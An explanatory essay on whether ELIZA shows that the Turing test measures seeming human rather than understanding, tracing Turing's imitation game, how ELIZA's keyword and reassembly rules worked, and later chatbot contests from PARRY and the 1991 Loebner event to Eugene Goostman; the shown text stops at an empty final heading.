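# ELIZA, the Turing test and the gap between seeming human and understanding

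## What is the argument from ELIZA against the Turing test?

In the Turing test, a judge converses by text and must tell a machine from a human. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think, and called it the imitation game. ELIZA is a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) between 1964 and 1966. It picked out keywords and turned people's own sentences into replies, yet some users believed that a human was answering or that the program understood them. Many writers have concluded from this that the test measures how human a machine seems, not whether it understands anything.

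The argument depends on the exact rules of the test and on words like "understand", which people use loosely, so it needs a longer explanation than the sentence or two textbooks tend to give it.

### The imitation game

Turing began with a game for three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight of a judge, whom Turing calls the "interrogator". The judge knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which. The man tries to make the judge answer wrongly. The woman tries to help the judge, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. Adding that she is the real woman doesn't help, because the man can write the same. The answers are typewritten, ideally sent by teleprinter, so that the judge can't use the players' voices to identify them. Turing then asked whether the judge would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

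Most later writers drop the man and the woman. In the three-party version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes, the judge questions a human and a machine and must say which is the human. The human tries to help and the machine tries to mislead. The judge knows from the start that one of the two is a machine, so has good reason to be suspicious. In a two-party test, the judge talks to a single partner and says whether it is a human or a machine. Turing also described a jury version of this form in 1952, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, and worried that jurors afraid of embarrassment would answer "machine" every time without proper thought.

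The judge may ask about almost anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (the witness declines, never having been able to write poetry), a chess problem, and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness waits about 30 seconds and answers 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Witnesses may boast about their strength or looks as much as they please, but the judge cannot demand a practical demonstration, because Turing wanted to separate a person's intellectual capacities from the physical ones.

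### The 70% forecast and the 30% pass mark

Turing did not specify how long a game should last, or how many games a machine should play before anyone draws a conclusion. But he predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits would play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the witnesses correctly after five minutes of questioning.

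In other words, the judge would be wrong at least 30% of the time, and later writers turned that figure into a pass mark. The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) stated that a computer passes if people mistake it for a human more than 30% of the time in five-minute conversations. The university announced that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had passed because it convinced 33% of 30 judges that it was human. HuffPost UK's *Why Eugene Goostman Did Not Pass the Turing Test* attributed the claim to a confusion between what Turing predicted and what he counted as passing. Shieber (2014), in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed*, made the same objection and gave a stricter standard, by which a machine passes when judges do no better than chance at identifying it. With two witnesses, chance is 50%, so a judge who is right 70% of the time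 does much better than chance.

Turing's predictions also strongly suggest that he did not equate reaching the 70% figure with passing the test. He expected machines to reach that figure by about 2000, but said in 1952 that a machine would need at least another hundred years to pass the unrestricted test. There is still no agreed way to score the game. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some accounts use Turing's forecast as the pass mark, some require the machine to beat chance, and others compare the judge's accuracy with that of a judge in the original game, played with a man and a woman.

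### ELIZA and its successors

Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a program that people conversed with by typewriter. Its best-known script, or set of keywords and rules, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly reflects a patient's words back. When a user typed that her boyfriend had made her come, the program, which had no knowledge of boyfriends, returned her statement with "my" and "me" changed to "your" and "you". Weizenbaum built it as a platform for experiments on how people interpret what they read, not to pass Turing's test, as Shrager (2024) points out in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*. People's reactions to the program troubled him. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* retells the most famous episode, in which his secretary, who had watched him write the program over many months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to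 it alone.

ELIZA ran on fixed scripts and learned nothing from language, and *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) notes this difference from today's chatbots. Systems such as ChatGPT are built around a large language model, which is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a great many numerical values adjusted in training. Its basic training is to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, repeats the nickname "super-autocomplete" as a first approximation. The old argument matters again because, with suitable prompts, judges have taken large language models for human as often as they took actual people, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. If ELIZA's case shows that the Turing test measures the wrong thing, that result is little evidence of what the models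 understand.

### Five terms

*Perceived humanness* is the degree to which a judge believes a conversational partner is human. Someone who phones a friend, hears a recorded "Hello?" and starts talking has briefly mistaken a recording for a person. The recording doesn't change when the caller notices the mistake, so perceived humanness is a fact about the caller.

*Competence* is the ability to do a task correctly, including in new cases, regardless of the impression the system makes. A pocket calculator is competent at multiplication because it gives the right product even for pairs of numbers it has never been given before, though it doesn't seem human.

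*Understanding* is the hardest term to define. Here it means grasping what is said well enough to draw inferences from it, apply it to new cases and notice contradictions. A traveller who understands that the last bus leaves at ten will not be waiting at the stop at half past ten, and will object if the same speaker suggests catching the eleven o'clock. Turing made a similar distinction in a passage that Rapaport quotes, which describes using an oral examination to find out whether a candidate really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Whether understanding requires anything more, such as conscious experience, is disputed.

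The *ELIZA effect* is people's tendency to credit a program with more understanding than it has. For example, a man tells his phone's voice assistant that he has had a terrible day, it plays the stock reply "I'm sorry to hear that", and he feels that it has understood his situation. He can feel this without believing that the phone is a person, and Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program. The ELIZA effect can therefore occur without any perceived humanness, although accounts of ELIZA often conflate the two. Some writers also extend the term to cover people who attribute consciousness to a machine.

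In psychological testing, a test has *construct validity* if it measures the property it is said to measure. Rapaport gives the example of a televised cooking contest in which a judge who hates blue cheese marks down a blue-cheese dish that other judges would love. The scores then reflect that judge's palate as well as the chef's skill, so treating them as a measure of skill alone raises a problem of construct validity.

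### The argument in steps

A compact statement of the argument comes from Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs. ELIZA fooled some people into believing that they were talking to a real person, and did so with simple rules and superficial tricks. Plaat concludes that the test is a poor instrument for identifying true artificial intelligence, since what it directly examines is whether humans think that the computer behaves like another human. Spelled out, and with "understanding" in place of "intelligence", the reasoning runs like this:

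1. Some people who conversed with ELIZA took it for a human being.
2. ELIZA understood nothing of what they wrote.
3. Therefore, seeming human to people is not enough for understanding.
4. Therefore, the Turing test measures perceived humanness and not understanding.

Hardly anyone disputes the second step. Shrager writes that "we can all agree" ELIZA was not intelligent. It also lacked understanding under the definition above, because its rules rearranged a sentence in the same way whatever the words meant.

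The third step follows from the first two by elementary logic. It denies a general claim, namely that whatever people take for human understands. One counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, as one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, and ELIZA is the counterexample. Write H(x) for "some people take x for a human being", U(x) for "x understands", and e for ELIZA. Then:

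H(e) and not U(e); therefore it is not the case that, for every x, if H(x) then U(x).

The argument does not depend on how many people ELIZA misled, or for how long. Anyone who rejects its conclusion has to deny either that people took ELIZA for human or that ELIZA understood nothing.

The conclusion is also modest. Even if it is true, seeming human could be excellent evidence of understanding, since nearly everything that people take for human is human. Some harder feat, such as repeatedly seeming human to a wary judge, might also be impossible without understanding.

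A variant of the argument begins with people like the secretary, who did not take ELIZA for a person but apparently felt that it understood. It follows just as validly from her case that seeming to understand is not enough for understanding. But her case is less like a Turing test, because a judge in the test has to say which witness is human, and the secretary never got that question wrong.

With the fourth step the subject changes. Everything up to that point concerns ELIZA and the people who typed to it. The fourth step is about a test with rules, and those people were not playing by them. They had no human witness to compare the program with, and nobody had given them the job of unmasking it. To pass, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, a machine must survive questioning by someone who knows that one of the two witnesses is a machine, and must do so with a high rate of success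 over repeated trials. So the argument needs a premise about how the test is run:

- The rules of the test do not prevent the kind of mistake that ELIZA's users made.

The argument from ELIZA may hold for some versions of the Turing test and fail for others. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) point out that there are many Turing tests, depending on who the judges are, how long the test lasts and what subjects it covers. A trick that works in five minutes of small talk might fail in a whole day of questions on any subject.

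Then there are the people who judge. Turing wanted average judges, and in 1952 he added that they should not be experts on machines. One of his reasons, as Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, reads him, was that experts lean the other way: a person who can explain and predict what a machine does feels little temptation to see intelligence in it. Rapaport separates "credulous" judges, ordinary people who have a friendly chat and cannot tell the machine from a human, or do not care to, from "incredulous" ones, experts who probe for weaknesses and find them. An argument that moves from ELIZA's users to the judges in a test therefore also assumes:

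- The judges are people who are liable to make that mistake.

Even with both premises in place, something is missing. Suppose that a machine without understanding can sometimes pass. A driving test sometimes passes bad drivers, and it still measures driving. Nor does it settle the matter that the judge's verdict is, by the rules, an opinion about who is human. A mercury thermometer registers nothing but the height of a column, and measures temperature by doing so, because the height follows the temperature. In the same way a test could register perceived humanness and thereby measure understanding, provided that the two went together under the conditions of the test. To conclude that it measures the one "and not" the other, the argument has to assume that they do not:

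- Under the conditions of the test, how human a machine seems is not a reliable sign of whether it understands.

This last premise is a claim about construct validity, and its defenders support it with more than ELIZA. Plaat adds that some human behaviour is unintelligent and that some intelligent behaviour, such as doing long sums quickly and correctly, is not human. A machine is more likely to pass the test if it hides such abilities. Turing's imaginary witness pauses for half a minute and gives the wrong total, and it would have seemed less human if it had answered 105721 at once.

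## How did ELIZA converse without understanding?

Anyone can check the claim that ELIZA understood nothing, because Weizenbaum described its procedure in his 1966 paper and printed its therapist script in an appendix. He wanted readers to lose their awe of the program, and wrote that a program seems magical until someone explains it plainly, when the observer thinks "I could have written that". He didn't publish the code, but in 2021 researchers found a printout of an early version among his papers at MIT. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe in *ELIZA Reanimated* how they got it running again. With the published script, it reproduced the published conversation except for two lines, which need features this version lacks. The 1966 paper is therefore a good guide to what the program did.

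### From a typed line to a reply

ELIZA reads the typed statement from left to right and looks up each word in a dictionary of keywords. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried by 1966 held about 50 keywords. With the therapist script, the program also swaps pronouns as it reads, so that "my" becomes "your", "I" becomes "you" and "you" becomes "I".

ELIZA transforms only one phrase or sentence at a time. When it reaches a comma or full stop, it deletes everything after the mark if it has already found a keyword, and everything before the mark otherwise. It keeps the first half of "I need some help, that much seems certain", because "I" is a keyword. It keeps the second half of "It's true. I am unhappy".

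Many sentences contain several keywords, so the script ranks some of them, and ELIZA responds to the one with the highest rank. Weizenbaum's example is "I know everybody laughed at me", in which both "I" and "everybody" are keywords. If ELIZA responded to "I", it might only return the sentence with "You say" in front. Weizenbaum gave "everybody" the higher rank because people who complain about everybody usually have somebody specific in mind. ELIZA can then reply, "Who in particular are you thinking of?"

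Each keyword has one or more *decomposition rules*, which are patterns for splitting the sentence into numbered parts. ELIZA tries them in order until one fits. Each decomposition rule has its own list of *reassembly rules*, which are templates for the reply. Each time the pattern fits, ELIZA uses the next template in the list, returning to the top after it has used them all.

A rule can also make ELIZA abandon a keyword and try another. "Like" has a high rank because it often signals a comparison, but it can also be a verb. The published script treats it as a comparison only if "am", "is", "are" or "was" comes somewhere before it, and otherwise moves on to the next keyword. This often works, but the script also treats "My father was sure I would like Paris" as a comparison, and ELIZA replies "IN WHAT WAY".

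If a line contains no keyword, ELIZA prints either a stock remark or a reply it saved earlier. The therapist script has four stock remarks, including "PLEASE GO ON" and "I AM NOT SURE I UNDERSTAND YOU FULLY". Whenever "my" is the highest-ranked keyword in a line, ELIZA makes a second reply from that line and adds it to a queue. When a later line has no keyword and a counter in the program is in the right state, ELIZA prints the oldest reply in the queue and deletes it.

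The script is separate data that ELIZA loads when it starts. Weizenbaum reported scripts in Welsh and German as well as English, and the therapist script is called DOCTOR. Hay (2024), in *Joseph Weizenbaum (1923-2008)*, notes that the early version began by asking the user to choose a script by number. In the restored version, users can change the rules during a conversation. Lane and colleagues typed in a new rule for "hi", and ELIZA applied it to the next line.

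### One sentence in full

Weizenbaum explained the method with the sentence "It seems that you hate me". To keep the example simple, he left out the swapping of pronouns. The decomposition rule is

(0 YOU 0 ME)

in which 0 stands for any number of words, including none. The sentence fits the rule because it contains "you" and ends with "me", and ELIZA splits it into four parts:

| Part | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
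|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0 | YOU | 0 | ME |
| Text | It seems that | you | hate | me |

The reassembly rule is

(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)

in which 3 stands for the third part. ELIZA copies the fixed words, puts "hate" in the gap and prints "WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I HATE YOU". It discards the other three parts.

Any number other than 0 in a decomposition rule matches exactly that many words. The rule (0 YOU 1 ME) would also fit this sentence, but not "It seems you hate and love me", which has three words between "you" and "me". Neither rule depends on what the words in the gap mean. If the user typed "It seems that you blorp me", ELIZA would ask what made her think it blorped her.

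The published DOCTOR script changes the pronouns first, so the corresponding rule is (0 I 0 YOU). "WHAT MAKES YOU THINK" is the third of several templates for that rule, so a user who typed the sentence at the start of a session would instead get "WHY DO YOU THINK I HATE YOU".

### The published conversation

The conversation in Weizenbaum's paper opens with "Men are all alike". ELIZA recognizes two keywords, "alike", which has rank 10, and "are", which has no rank. It follows the higher-ranked keyword to a list of remarks about similarity and prints the first, "IN WHAT WAY". If it had followed "are" instead, it would have replied "DID YOU THINK THEY MIGHT NOT BE ALL ALIKE". When the user later types "You are like my father in some ways", ELIZA goes to the same list and prints the second remark, "WHAT RESEMBLANCE DO YOU SEE".

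The third line is "Well, my boyfriend made me come here". "Well" is not a keyword, so ELIZA deletes it when it reaches the comma. It changes the rest to "your boyfriend made you come here" and takes "my" as the keyword. The first pattern for "my" requires a word that the script labels as family, such as "mother" or "wife". "Boyfriend" has no such label, so ELIZA uses a pattern that matches anything containing "your". The first template for that pattern repeats the sentence from "your" onward.

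The same line also goes into the queue. ELIZA picks one of four templates at random, in this case one that puts "DOES THAT HAVE ANYTHING TO DO WITH THE FACT THAT" in front of the sentence. Twelve lines later the user types the word "Bullies". It is not a keyword, so ELIZA prints the waiting reply and seems to link bullies to the boyfriend. Any other input without a keyword would have produced the same question. The queue also held her remarks about her mother and father by then, but ELIZA used the one about her boyfriend because it had been there longest.

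The questions about her family come from the script's four templates for "my" followed by a family word, used in the order listed, though they look like a therapist's follow-up questions. The program prints a request to hear more about her family, a question about who else in it takes care of her, the phrase "YOUR FATHER", and a question about what else comes to mind when she thinks of him. Weizenbaum (1967) pointed out in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that any continuity a reader finds in the conversation, apart from the last reply, is an illusion. Every other reply responds only to the line just before it.

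### Why a psychotherapist?

Most conversations would expose such a program within a few lines, because people expect their partners to know things. Weizenbaum chose the psychiatric interview because it is one of the few kinds of conversation in which one party can act as if he knows almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", she assumes that he has a reason for asking. Shrager's *ELIZA Reinterpreted* quotes a later interview in which Weizenbaum gave the example of a psychiatrist who asks about the fishing fleet in San Francisco without the patient wondering how such a clever man can know nothing about it.

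The setting therefore replaced some of the stored knowledge the program would otherwise have needed, but it also depended on the user's cooperation. Weizenbaum told people new to the program to imagine the kind of problem they might take to a psychiatrist, and never to leave the role of patient. When users left that role, he reported in 1967, the replies quickly got worse.

ELIZA's method also works outside therapy. In *Social Interaction with Computers*, Pruijt (2006) rebuilt ELIZA in a spreadsheet and gave it the part of a lecturer who advises students on their research. When a user proposes aggression as a variable, the program asks how he thinks he will measure it, a question it can ask about any variable. According to Pruijt, the conversation can be fairly realistic as long as the user can naturally be expected to supply all the substance. Patients and students with research plans meet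 this condition, but a judge in a Turing test has no obligation to supply the substance.

### Where the method breaks

Since the published script is complete enough to work through by hand, readers can find its failures without a computer.

ELIZA responds to factual questions without answering them. If the user types "What is the capital of France", the keyword is "what", and ELIZA replies "WHY DO YOU ASK". (The user has to omit the question mark because the MIT system treated it as a command to delete the line.) If the user repeats the question, ELIZA replies "DOES THAT QUESTION INTEREST YOU". Hay compared the published script with two earlier drafts and found that Weizenbaum had increased the number of replies to "what" from three to nine, and had made "how" and "when" use the same list. Hay sees in the drafts a gradual improvement in the program's ability to hide its lack of understanding.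 Input containing a number can crash the early version that Lane and colleagues restored, as "you are 999 today" does.

ELIZA does not detect contradictions between a user's statements. If a user types "I am not married", ELIZA asks whether he came because he is not married. If he then types "My wife is angry with me", it finds "wife" among its family words and prints "TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY". Weizenbaum used a similar case to explain that a better program should tentatively infer that the man is divorced or a widower. ELIZA can even contradict the line it is answering. Its pattern for unhappy users looks for "I am", then any number of words, then "sad" or a similar word. "I am not sad" fits this pattern, and the first reply template gives "I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE SAD".

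ELIZA also fails to handle references to earlier topics, despite the queue. If the woman in the published conversation had followed her remark about her boyfriend with "Did my boyfriend make me come here", ELIZA would have replied "WHY DO YOU SAY YOUR BOYFRIEND MAKE YOU COME HERE", even though the line she had just typed contained the answer. If a user types "Do you remember my yacht", it prints "DID YOU THINK I WOULD FORGET YOUR YACHT", whether or not anyone has mentioned a yacht.

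ELIZA's replies are sometimes ungrammatical too. One template for remarks about the program itself puts "WHAT ABOUT YOUR OWN" before whatever followed the word "your". This works for "your spoon", but when Lane and colleagues typed "your spoon is too big", the program replied "WHAT ABOUT YOUR OWN SPOON IS TOO BIG".

### What Weizenbaum wanted it for

Shrager argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum wanted to study the people who used ELIZA. That would help explain why he built a program that was best at hiding how little it understood.

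Part of Shrager's evidence is a 1962 article on a board game similar to Go, in which Weizenbaum showed how a simple strategy could create an illusion of spontaneous play. He suggested, acidly, that people who wrote "artificially intelligent" programs could measure their success by the percentage of observers they fooled, multiplied by the time the observers took to catch on. In the 1966 paper, Weizenbaum calls ELIZA a program "for the study of" communication between people and machines, and he proposes experiments. For instance, a researcher might gradually make the script worse to find out when people stop believing that a human is typing. Shrager also cites an unpublished outline, signed by Weizenbaum, of further experiments on how people come to feel understood when the other party has grasped only a fragment of what they said. Weizenbaum never carried out the plan, but a group at Massachusetts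 General Hospital did use ELIZA for research on conversation.

This makes a good case that research was one purpose of ELIZA, but a weaker case that Weizenbaum had no interest in building a conversational program. In his 1966 paper, he also hoped that a more advanced version would learn from the people it talked to and become an interesting and useful partner. The web page *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* describes the program as "intended as a general conversational agent", and Lane and colleagues, including Shrager, find it unclear whether he meant ELIZA to be an AI or something of an "anti-AI". He could well have wanted both a talking program and a way to study its users.

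### What the program leaves out

Weizenbaum did not think conversation was a good test of understanding. He wrote in 1966 that the crucial test is whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what he is told. To do that, a program must at least keep some of what it is told. ELIZA discards every line except those in the queue, which it stores as finished replies rather than facts. It has no record that the user has a boyfriend or that he wanted her to come, so its rules cannot combine those facts with anything she types later. It also has no way to mark a statement as true or false, so it cannot detect when a new statement contradicts an earlier one.

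Weizenbaum conceded that the script contains some information about the world, such as the label that groups "mother" with "wife" and the idea that "everybody" usually means someone specific. But these are his own observations, and ELIZA applies them wherever the right string of letters appears, so it can answer "Everybody needs sleep" with "CAN YOU THINK OF ANYONE IN PARTICULAR".

A program that can't draw inferences or notice contradictions doesn't understand what people tell it. The ELIZA therapist of 1966 also falls short of a looser definition that Weizenbaum offered in 1967. He argued that no human being fully understands another, so it only makes sense to speak of a machine's understanding relative to some purpose. He credited the programs in that paper with understanding what they were told, but they included a rewritten ELIZA that could calculate the area of a ball after checking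 with the user that a ball is a sphere. People feel understood, he wrote, when their partner asks relevant questions and finally answers theirs or solves their problem. The 1966 therapist often seems to ask relevant questions, but its rules give it no way to work out an answer.

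## Did ELIZA or programs like it pass a Turing test before large language models?

Neither ELIZA nor any program like it passed a Turing test before large language models. ELIZA misled some people in the 1960s, but none of them was judging a Turing test, and it has not passed any of the controlled tests that have included it since 2023. Some later chatbots were tested by judges who knew they were looking for a machine. Five of ten judges took one chatbot for a human in 1991, and ten of 30 took another for a human in 2014. But the 1991 contest restricted the conversations so heavily that it was hardly the test Turing described, and in 2014 the other 20 judges were right.

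Accounts of ELIZA often conflate people who did not know a program was involved with people who knew and confided in it anyway. A judge in a Turing test has to try to tell whether they are talking to a human or a program, and neither group was doing that.

### People who did not know

The earliest claim that ELIZA passed for human comes from Weizenbaum (1966), who wrote that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that it was not human and called this "a striking form of Turing's test". He did not say how many subjects there were, how long they talked or what he had told them beforehand. He didn't treat the remark as a result, and in the next sentence he asked what experimental design would make the test "more nearly rigorous and airtight". He proposed experiments in the same paper but never ran them. Pruijt calls the information in the literature about ELIZA's effect on users anecdotal,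 and this remark gives less detail than an anecdote would.

Daniel Bobrow tells a fuller story about a copy of ELIZA in *A Turing Test Passed*, an undated two-page account. He worked at Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a consulting firm near MIT. He writes that a BBN vice-president came to the computer room at about nine one Saturday morning, hoping to use the computer for a sales demonstration. A programmer who had just got a version of the DOCTOR program running had left a note on the teletype, telling people to type all messages there and end them with a full stop. The vice-president thought the note meant that the teletype was connected to the one in Bobrow's home, so he began typing messages meant for Bobrow.

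He typed that he might make some additional sales, and the program printed a question about why he wasn't sure. When he typed that his customers had never seen a demonstration, it replied with a question about whether this meant very much to him. He typed that this was ridiculous, and the reply was a question about what he meant by that. He then typed that Bobrow should phone him, but he forgot the full stop, so the program printed nothing. Furious, he telephoned Bobrow, woke him and asked why he was being so "snotty". He read out the conversation while Bobrow laughed, and it took Bobrow a while to convince him that he had been typing to the computer.

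The program was written in the programming language Lisp and ran on a PDP-1 computer, so it was not Weizenbaum's original. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Bernie Cosell, a programmer at BBN, wrote a Lisp version on the firm's PDP-1 from the description in the 1966 paper. The vice-president very probably talked to Cosell's program.

Pruijt, who knew the story from later retellings, found it hard to believe because it relies so much on coincidence. Bobrow's account relies on it less, since the note made the mistake easy to make. But even if every detail is accurate, the title is wrong. The vice-president had no reason to suspect a machine, and he was trying to get access to a computer, not to find out who was answering. He did notice that something was wrong with the replies, but he thought Bobrow was being rude.

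In 1989 an undergraduate at University College Dublin deliberately caused a similar mistake. In *How my program passed the Turing Test*, Humphrys (2008) describes MGonz, his ELIZA-like program that insulted people, asked about their sex lives and refused to believe the answers. He connected it to his account on BITNET, a network of university computers. While he was logged out, it replied to people who had messaged him expecting to reach him.

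On 2 May 1989 a user at Drake University in Iowa sent a message and stayed for an hour and a half, getting more and more angry. He came close several times to realising that he was talking to a program, but he never did. He complained that Humphrys sounded like a robot that repeats everything, asked whether two people were using the account, and supposed that Humphrys had stored his stock phrases on special keys. Weizenbaum had written in 1966 that when a reply is hard to make sense of, people may invent a more complicated explanation before they give up their picture of the partner.

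Luck also helped. MGonz first asked about the user's sex life because the word "there" in his message somehow matched a list of sex words. Later, when he told it to type something new, it replied that Paris is a beautiful city, because "new" matched a list of holiday words. The user remarked that Humphrys had finally said something different.

Humphrys attributes the program's success to surprise and to emotions that stopped the user from thinking clearly. His records support the first explanation, since friends who knew about the program had short, bland conversations with it. But several people who came across it without warning backed off at once, so the Drake conversation was the best of an unknown number of conversations. Humphrys mentions an even more effective program, Jenny18, which posed as an 18-year-old woman looking for cybersex in chat rooms in 2001 and 2002. Its author told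 him that it had 500 versions of "Huh?" and "I don't understand".

Humphrys concludes that unintelligent programs have passed the Turing test many times, though he concedes that this depends on how one defines the rules. The important rule here is that the judge knows a machine may be answering. His own evidence suggests that MGonz would have done badly under that rule, since it did not fool people who had been forewarned.

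### People who knew

Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave her alone with ELIZA, but both times he told the story, he said she knew it was a program. In 1967 he wrote that "of course, she knew she was talking to a machine", and in his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, that she "surely knew it to be merely a computer program". Berry and Ciston (2024), two researchers who study ELIZA's history, quote the two accounts side by side. Writers often tell the story as if ELIZA had fooled her. Shah, Warwick and colleagues (2016), in *Can Machines Talk?*, for example, count her among the people it deceived.

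Weizenbaum drew different lessons from the same facts in the two versions. In 1967 he thought the episode showed how well the program maintained an illusion of understanding. By 1976 he was warning that very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

The episode is weak evidence for either lesson. A woman was about to type something, probably personal, while her employer watched, and she asked him to leave. People also want privacy when they write in a diary, though they don't believe the diary understands them. She may have felt ELIZA understood her, but Weizenbaum doesn't report anything she said about it.

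Later writers have also confused the secretary with the "young lady" in the published conversation, who complains about her boyfriend. Berry and Ciston and their colleagues considered whether one or both women were fictional or composites of several users. In an August 2024 update, they wrote that they were fairly certain of the secretary's name. It is still doubtful that the young lady was a real person. She hopes to get along with her father in a March 1965 version of the conversation, but with her mother in the published one. According to *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA*, Weizenbaum almost certainly constructed the published conversation for his paper, or at least heavily cleaned up a real one. The conversation illustrates how the program worked but isn't evidence of how a real user reacted.

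Some people who knew what ELIZA was were not impressed. On the same website, Jeff Barnett, who worked at a research centre that had its own copy, recalls that a colleague invited two psychology professors to see it. They laughed and kept saying that the program was perfect. One of them eventually explained that it was perfect for showing students how not to do Rogerian therapy.

### ELIZA in the laboratory

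In at least one psychological study, published in 1967, McGuire, Lorch and Quarton of Massachusetts General Hospital used Weizenbaum's original program with a slightly different script, called YapYap. In an exchange that Berry and Ciston reproduce, a subject says he has been very depressed, and the program asks to hear more about these feelings. He answers that they usually start when he goes to work, and it asks him to elaborate.

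Printouts of the subjects' conversations turned up decades later in the sociologist Harold Garfinkel's papers. *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* calls them the only known conversations between real people and the original program, apart from the doubtful one in Weizenbaum's paper.

The researchers valued ELIZA because it kept one side of a conversation stable while they analysed the other. This purpose differs from that of a Turing test, in which judges try to pick out the machine. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* quotes their complaint that plausible conversations often led to disputes about the computer's "alleged intelligence", which could distract people from its use in research.

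### PARRY and the psychiatrists

Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, wrote a program called PARRY that simulated a patient with paranoia. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes his 1972 trial of PARRY as perhaps the first controlled experiment modelled on the Turing test. Psychiatrists tried to tell PARRY from real patients using transcripts of typed conversations, and did no better than chance. Shah and colleagues report a second trial, from 1979, in which psychiatrists were right five times and wrong five times.

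These judges were experts, and they knew that one of the patients was a program. But in the 1972 trial they only read transcripts and could not question a patient they suspected. They were also comparing PARRY with people whose illness can make them unresponsive or lead them to change the subject abruptly, as a program does when it misses the point of a question. The 1979 sample was also very small. Judges who could spot the program three times out of four would still have about an 8% chance of getting five or fewer right out of ten.

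Weizenbaum answered with a parody. He announced a model of infantile autism that responded to nothing and needed only an ordinary typewriter, with no computer attached. His point was that a program can easily match a patient's behaviour if that behaviour demands little, which could also be said of the therapist his own program imitated.

### The Loebner contest of 1991

On 8 November 1991, Boston's Computer Museum hosted a contest that its organizers billed as the first actual Turing test. Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theatre equipment, established its prize, and a committee that included Weizenbaum spent almost two years planning the event. The committee realized that no program had any chance in an unrestricted test, so it limited each witness, human or machine, to a single topic and forbade the judges to use "trickery or guile".

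The ten judges had answered a newspaper advertisement and had no special expertise in computer science. They knew that at least two witnesses were human and at least two were programs. The organizers had planned for four humans and six programs, but faulty equipment left them with only two humans. They also cut each conversation from about 15 minutes to about seven to meet press deadlines.

Each judge ranked the eight witnesses from least to most human and drew a line between the machines and the people. According to Shieber's figures, the judges mistook programs for humans in eight of 60 verdicts (13%) and humans for programs in three of 20 (15%).

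All three times a judge mistook a human for a machine, the human was Cynthia Clay, who talked about Shakespeare. At least one judge decided that no human would know so much about him. Robert Epstein, who organized the contest, counted only two such mistakes. They may have led judges to mistake programs for humans too. Only two humans were left, the announced minimum, so a judge who put Clay among the machines had to put a program among the humans. Shieber thinks this might explain one or two of those errors.

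On average, the judges ranked both humans above all six programs. But half the judges mistook the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, for a person, accounting for five of the eight times a judge made that mistake about any program. Three of those five judges ranked it above at least one of the humans. It worked largely as ELIZA did. For example, when a judge wrote that he was ready for some fun, it asked why he needed to tell it that he was ready for some fun. More than one judge found the programs disappointing after ELIZA, which they had tried during their interviews for the job.

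Weintraub had chosen "whimsical conversation" as his topic. Shieber, a referee at the contest, compares this with PARRY's paranoia, because judges could take the program's nonsense for whimsy. The ban on trickery also protected the program. After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked it. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, and then asking the same question several times, both of which the rules prohibited.

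### Eliza against its successors

In 2012, Shah and colleagues compared an online version of ELIZA with five later chatbots. They recruited 116 people, more than half of them undergraduates, partly through their own universities in Britain, Spain and China. The participants talked to the programs over the internet and scored each from 0 to 100, where 50 meant good but still machinelike and 100 meant humanlike.

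| Program | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Eliza | 24.86 |
| Ultra Hal | 40.20 |
| JFred | 46.43 |
| Elbot | 49.12 |
| Cleverbot | 62.18 |
| Eugene Goostman | 63.56 |

The researchers stated that this was not a Turing test. None of the witnesses was human, and the participants didn't have to decide which witnesses were human. They also knew in advance that Eliza was a program, because the researchers had no time to disguise its website. This may have lowered Eliza's score, so it is hard to interpret how far it trailed the other programs. Despite the warning, one participant gave Eliza 100, and another suspected that one of the programs might be a human acting like a bot.

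### Eugene Goostman and the 33%

By 2014 Eugene Goostman had done well with judges who were looking for a machine. It was runner-up in the Loebner contests of 2005 and 2008. Shah and colleagues report that almost a third of the judges failed to identify it as the machine at Bletchley Park in June 2012, in another event for Turing's centenary.

The 33% that the University of Reading announced as a pass came from five-minute conversations at the Royal Society in London on 6 and 7 June 2014. That was ten of the 30 judges. If one of those ten had decided the other way, the rate would have been exactly 30% and the program would have failed, because the university required more than 30%. With so few judges, the result is compatible with an underlying rate from about 19% to 51% (a 95% confidence interval).

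The program also played a teenage boy, which gave the judges a reason to excuse odd or ignorant answers. One participant in the 2012 comparison, who did not know its name, labelled it "A Kid". A program in the 1991 contest had similarly posed as a seven-year-old, though it convinced only one judge.

The percentage of judges a program convinces is not enough to establish a pass without knowing what the judges were free to ask. In 1991, Weintraub's program exceeded the 30% mark by convincing half its judges in conversations of about seven minutes. That result need not count as a pass, because the judges had to stick to one topic and could not set traps.

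## How do ELIZA and modern models score in controlled Turing tests?

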